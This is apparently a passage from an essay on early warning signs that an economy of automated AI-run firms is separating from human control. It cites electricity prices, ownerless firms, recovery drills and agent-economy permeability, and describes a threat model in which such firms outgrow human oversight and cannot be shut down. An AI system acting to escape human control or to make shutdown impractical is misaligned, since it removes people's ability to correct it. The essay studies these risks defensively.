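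Early on, a self-sustaining economy of automated firms could look like an ordinary investment boom. Britain spent heavily on railways in the 1840s, and telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre in the 1990s than anyone could use at the time. Many investors lost their money, but passengers and internet users benefited for decades. Data centres are hard to classify as serving people or automated firms, since the same server can help a student with an essay and then plan deliveries for an automated mine. Growth in heavy industry would look different from an ordinary boom if the new factories mainly supplied other factories and households had still gained little from them ten years later.

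### Firms with no human behind them

Another sign would be a rise in the number of firms whose profits no living person can claim. Governments call the person who ultimately owns or controls a company its *beneficial owner*, and many require companies to name one. Nobody publishes a count of automated firms without one.

One warning sign would be a chain of shareholders that ends in two companies that own each other, or in a company whose last member left years earlier. Even a few such firms would matter if they held large assets and reinvested everything. Declaring no owner is a weaker sign, because it usually has an ordinary explanation. Britain asks companies to list anyone who holds more than 25% of their shares or votes, so a bakery owned equally by five sisters has no one to list, though a tax inspector could find the sisters in an afternoon. In 2018 the campaign group Global Witness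 found more than 300,000 companies that had declared nobody.

Governments have recently made this sign harder to see by limiting access to information about who owns companies. In 2022 the EU's highest court struck down general public access to ownership registers on privacy grounds. In March 2025 the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from a new duty to report their owners. If Argentina or Delaware passes its proposed law, it would be worth publishing, from the first year, how many firms are registered under it and what they own.

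### Electricity for data centres

Households already compete with machines for electricity, and unlike most of the other signs, this one has good public data. US data centres used about 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, three times as much as in 2014 and 4.4% of the country's electricity, according to the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The laboratory expected the share to reach between 6.7% and 12% by 2028. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030.

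Electricity prices have risen too. American households paid about 16.5 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2024 and a little over 17 cents in 2025. The largest jump came in the market run by PJM, the grid operator for about 67 million people between New Jersey and Chicago. PJM holds auctions in which power station owners promise to have capacity ready for a given year.

| Year beginning | Price of one megawatt of capacity, per day |
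|---|---|
| June 2024 | $28.92 |
| June 2025 | $269.92 |
| June 2026 | $329.17 |
| June 2027 | $333.44 |

The last two prices were the highest that PJM's rules allowed. PJM's independent market monitor estimated that data centres, including planned ones, accounted for $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion cost for the year beginning June 2025. The $9.3 billion comes to about $140 for each person PJM serves, although businesses pay part of it.

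Data centres can outbid households for electricity because it is a small part of their costs. Suppose a server with eight graphics processors draws 10 kilowatts and its owner rents it out for $16 an hour. At 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs $1.70 an hour. If the price doubled, the increase would take about a tenth of the rent, and the owner would probably keep the server running. A family that uses 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year would pay almost $1,800 more, and many families would have to turn down the heating or the air conditioning.

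Much of the rise has ordinary explanations. By the auction in which its price first jumped, PJM had also begun to give gas-fired power stations less credit for reliability, and owners were closing old plants. Utilities across the country have been replacing worn-out power lines. A study by the Berkeley laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that, between 2019 and 2024, prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew fastest, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid. That effect can reverse when a region runs short of power stations, as PJM's has.

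Politicians responded quickly. In June 2025 Texas passed a law that lets the grid operator cut off new data centres in an emergency. The next month Ohio's regulators told one utility to charge new data centres for at least 85% of the power they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. In November, Georgia's voters replaced two members of the commission that sets electricity prices, and Mikie Sherrill won the race for governor of New Jersey after promising to freeze utility bills. In January 2026 the White House and several governors urged PJM to hold a special auction in which technology companies would pay for new power stations. In March, several of the largest companies signed a voluntary pledge to cover the cost of the power they need.

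These responses count against the claim that nobody would step in. Voters noticed a price rise, blamed an industry and got rules within about a year. But the companies they blamed want their business and fear their governments. Nearly all the measures concern who pays for the electricity. None depends on what the computers are used for, so a data centre that served only automated mines could comply with all of them.

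Electricity use would become a serious warning sign if households bought less year after year because they couldn't afford it, while data centres used more and regulators tried and failed to limit this. Households buying less because they had better insulation or rooftop solar panels wouldn't count, so an analyst would have to look at prices and unpaid bills as well as consumption.

Land and water show less pressure so far. US data centres directly consumed about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, less than half a day of the country's public supply, though a single site can strain a dry county. US farmland averaged $4,350 an acre in 2025, up about 4% in a year, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Its survey doesn't record what buyers want the land for.

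Kulveit and colleagues also warn that if households came to account for a tiny share of spending, companies might stop maintaining the supply chains people depend on, because they could earn more elsewhere. Food prices might give little warning, since flour could stay cheap until the last mill closed and bread became scarce. Governments would therefore need to watch how much capacity remained to grow, process and deliver food.

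### How long it takes to stop a firm

The ability to close an automated firm, or to put people back in charge of it, depends on how long that takes and how much it costs. Nobody collects data on either. Andon Labs could presumably hand its café to a human manager in a day, but returning an automated power grid to human control might take months and require hundreds of engineers who are no longer available.

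Accidents and attacks provide some evidence of how well people can run a firm when its computers fail. In March 2019 hackers encrypted the computers of the Norwegian aluminium maker Norsk Hydro. The company kept many of its plants running by hand and on paper, with help from people who remembered the older methods, but still lost tens of millions of dollars. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and Delta Air Lines cancelled around 7,000 flights over the following days because its staff couldn't quickly work out where the crews were.

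Neither company was trying to escape control, and a firm can be hard to run by hand just because it is modern. Nobody could go back to connecting a country's telephone calls manually, and nobody worries about it. Recovery time becomes dangerous when it is longer than people can wait. If a city's shops and warehouses hold enough food for four days and an automated distributor needs three weeks to return to human management, the city can't switch the distributor off without running out of food, whatever the distributor has done.

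Regulators could use drills to measure how well automated firms can run without their agents. Since January 2025 the European Union has required banks and insurers to have plans for leaving the suppliers that run their critical computer systems. A similar rule might require each automated firm to operate without its agents for one weekend a year and report its output as a share of normal. A fall from 70% to 20% in three years would be a clear warning, and it would come while the firm was still cooperating. Firms would lobby against this because they would lose sales, and a country that required the drills would put its own firms at a disadvantage.

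### Measuring how separate an agent economy is

Several of these signs concern how far automated firms have drifted away from the human economy. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. It describes such an economy by how it arose and how separate it is from the human economy.

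An economy of automated firms can be *intentional*, if somebody designed it for a purpose, or *emergent*, if it grew out of many people's separate decisions. Its boundary can be *permeable* or *impermeable*, depending on how much events inside affect the outside and vice versa. This gives four combinations, and the first three examples below come from trials and markets that already exist.

| | Permeable | Impermeable |
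|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Anthropic's week of agents trading employees' belongings | Simulated markets such as Magentic Marketplace |
| Emergent | Agents shopping for people in ordinary online stores | Critch's production web, in its dealings with human customers |

Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading for an economy of AI agents that emerges without deliberate design and is closely connected to the human economy. They worry mainly about harm spreading between the two. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, trading programs helped wipe roughly $1 trillion off the value of US shares within minutes, before prices recovered. Agents that negotiate thousands of times a second could cause similar crashes in other markets, and people with weaker agents could lose out more often. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest partial barriers, such as a special currency for agents that people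 can exchange for dollars only under supervision. They also note that no single company or government controls how connected the two economies are, so changing this takes cooperation.

In the closed-economy scenario, the danger is that the agents' economy separates from the human one. A special currency that protected pensions from a crash among agents would also make it easier for automated firms to do without human customers. Tomašev and colleagues don't want complete separation, and write that a fully impermeable sandbox would be useless. They note that some separation might arise by itself if people and agents found it awkward to do business with each other. Critch's story depends on something like this, since the companies in it prefer partners that respond as fast as they do.

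The permeability of an agent economy could be measured in at least three ways, which can give opposite results. The simplest is the share of its sales and purchases that crosses its boundary. A second is how strongly a shock spreads, for example how much shop prices change when prices among agents fall by 10%. A third is how much land, power and water it takes from a supply that people also use. Suppose a group of automated firms sells only 2% of its output to people but uses 40% of a region's electricity. Measured by sales, it is almost sealed off, but a new smelter inside the group could still double a family's electricity bill.

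A single number would also hide any difference between how much the firms affect people and how much people affect the firms. Households in that region would feel every decision the group made, but the group would barely notice if they all stopped buying from it. An index should therefore report the two effects separately. A growing gap between them would be a better warning than a high or low figure for either.

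Drawing the boundary of such an economy is difficult in practice because an analyst would need to know which wallets and companies belong to agents. Even on Base, where every payment is public, Ling and colleagues couldn't determine how much of the trade was genuine. Studying shocks might be easier, because it doesn't require a complete list of members. For example, when the largest x402 facilitator introduced a fee in January 2026, an economist could have checked whether the prices of the data and computing services that agents buy also changed for human customers.

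A permeable agent economy isn't necessarily good for people either. A reader commenting on an article in Forethought's newsletter imagined most economic activity shifting to deals between agents. If people handled this badly, they might not benefit from the deals or be able to oversee them. If they handled it well, easy negotiation might let a factory pay its neighbours for the smoke it caused, or let strangers share the cost of a public good. The volume of trade between agents would be the same either way.

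### Which signs would come early enough

Some of these signs could appear while people still had many ways to respond, and others only late in the process. The order below is a rough guess that assumes automated firms develop gradually within today's economy.

| Sign | When it might appear | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, land or water becoming dearer | While companies are still building, as in PJM's region now | Make the firms pay, ration their use, refuse permits |
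| Wallets that live on their own earnings | Once agents can sell services reliably | Require a named owner, freeze the tokens |
| Heavy industry growing much faster than consumption | During the building boom | Tax or license the new plants |
| Labour's share falling rapidly | When firms replace workers in many industries at once | Spread share ownership while workers still have bargaining power |
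| Recovery by human managers taking longer | As experienced staff retire | Keep staff and run drills |
| Large firms with no human beneficiary | After owners leave or laws permit it | Change company law, seize the assets |
| Automated firms' sales turning inward | Once they make most of their own inputs | Cut off the inputs they still buy |
| Households' share of consumption collapsing | Years after sales turn inward | Little, unless owners or governments can still give orders |
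| Households losing food or water, or a failed attempt to close the firms | Last | Almost nothing |

The early signs are the least reliable. Electricity prices rise for many reasons and labour's share of income has been falling for decades, so a government that acted on either alone would probably hold back useful industries. The signs in the last two rows would convince nearly everyone, but by then the firms would no longer need workers, customers or outside suppliers, so people would have nothing to withhold from them. A shift towards firms selling mostly to each other may also come too late as a warning if they already make every essential part.

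A collapse in consumption's share might not cause much protest either, because households might not feel it. In the earlier example of firms that reinvest their earnings, households' share of output shrank to almost nothing, but they lost no income.

Official statistics could arrive too late to be useful even for the middle signs. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) first estimated US growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.5%, repeated that figure, and raised it to 2.2% a month later. Detailed input-output tables take much longer. BEA published the 2017 tables, which Binder used, in September 2023. If the economy doubled every 1.2 years, as in his calculation, it would grow about 32-fold in the six years before such a table was published.

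Payment records, electricity sales and company registers are available within weeks or months, so they would be more useful in a fast transition. A government could also start the recovery drills now, with a handful of warehouses and call centres, without first establishing whether a closed economy was forming.
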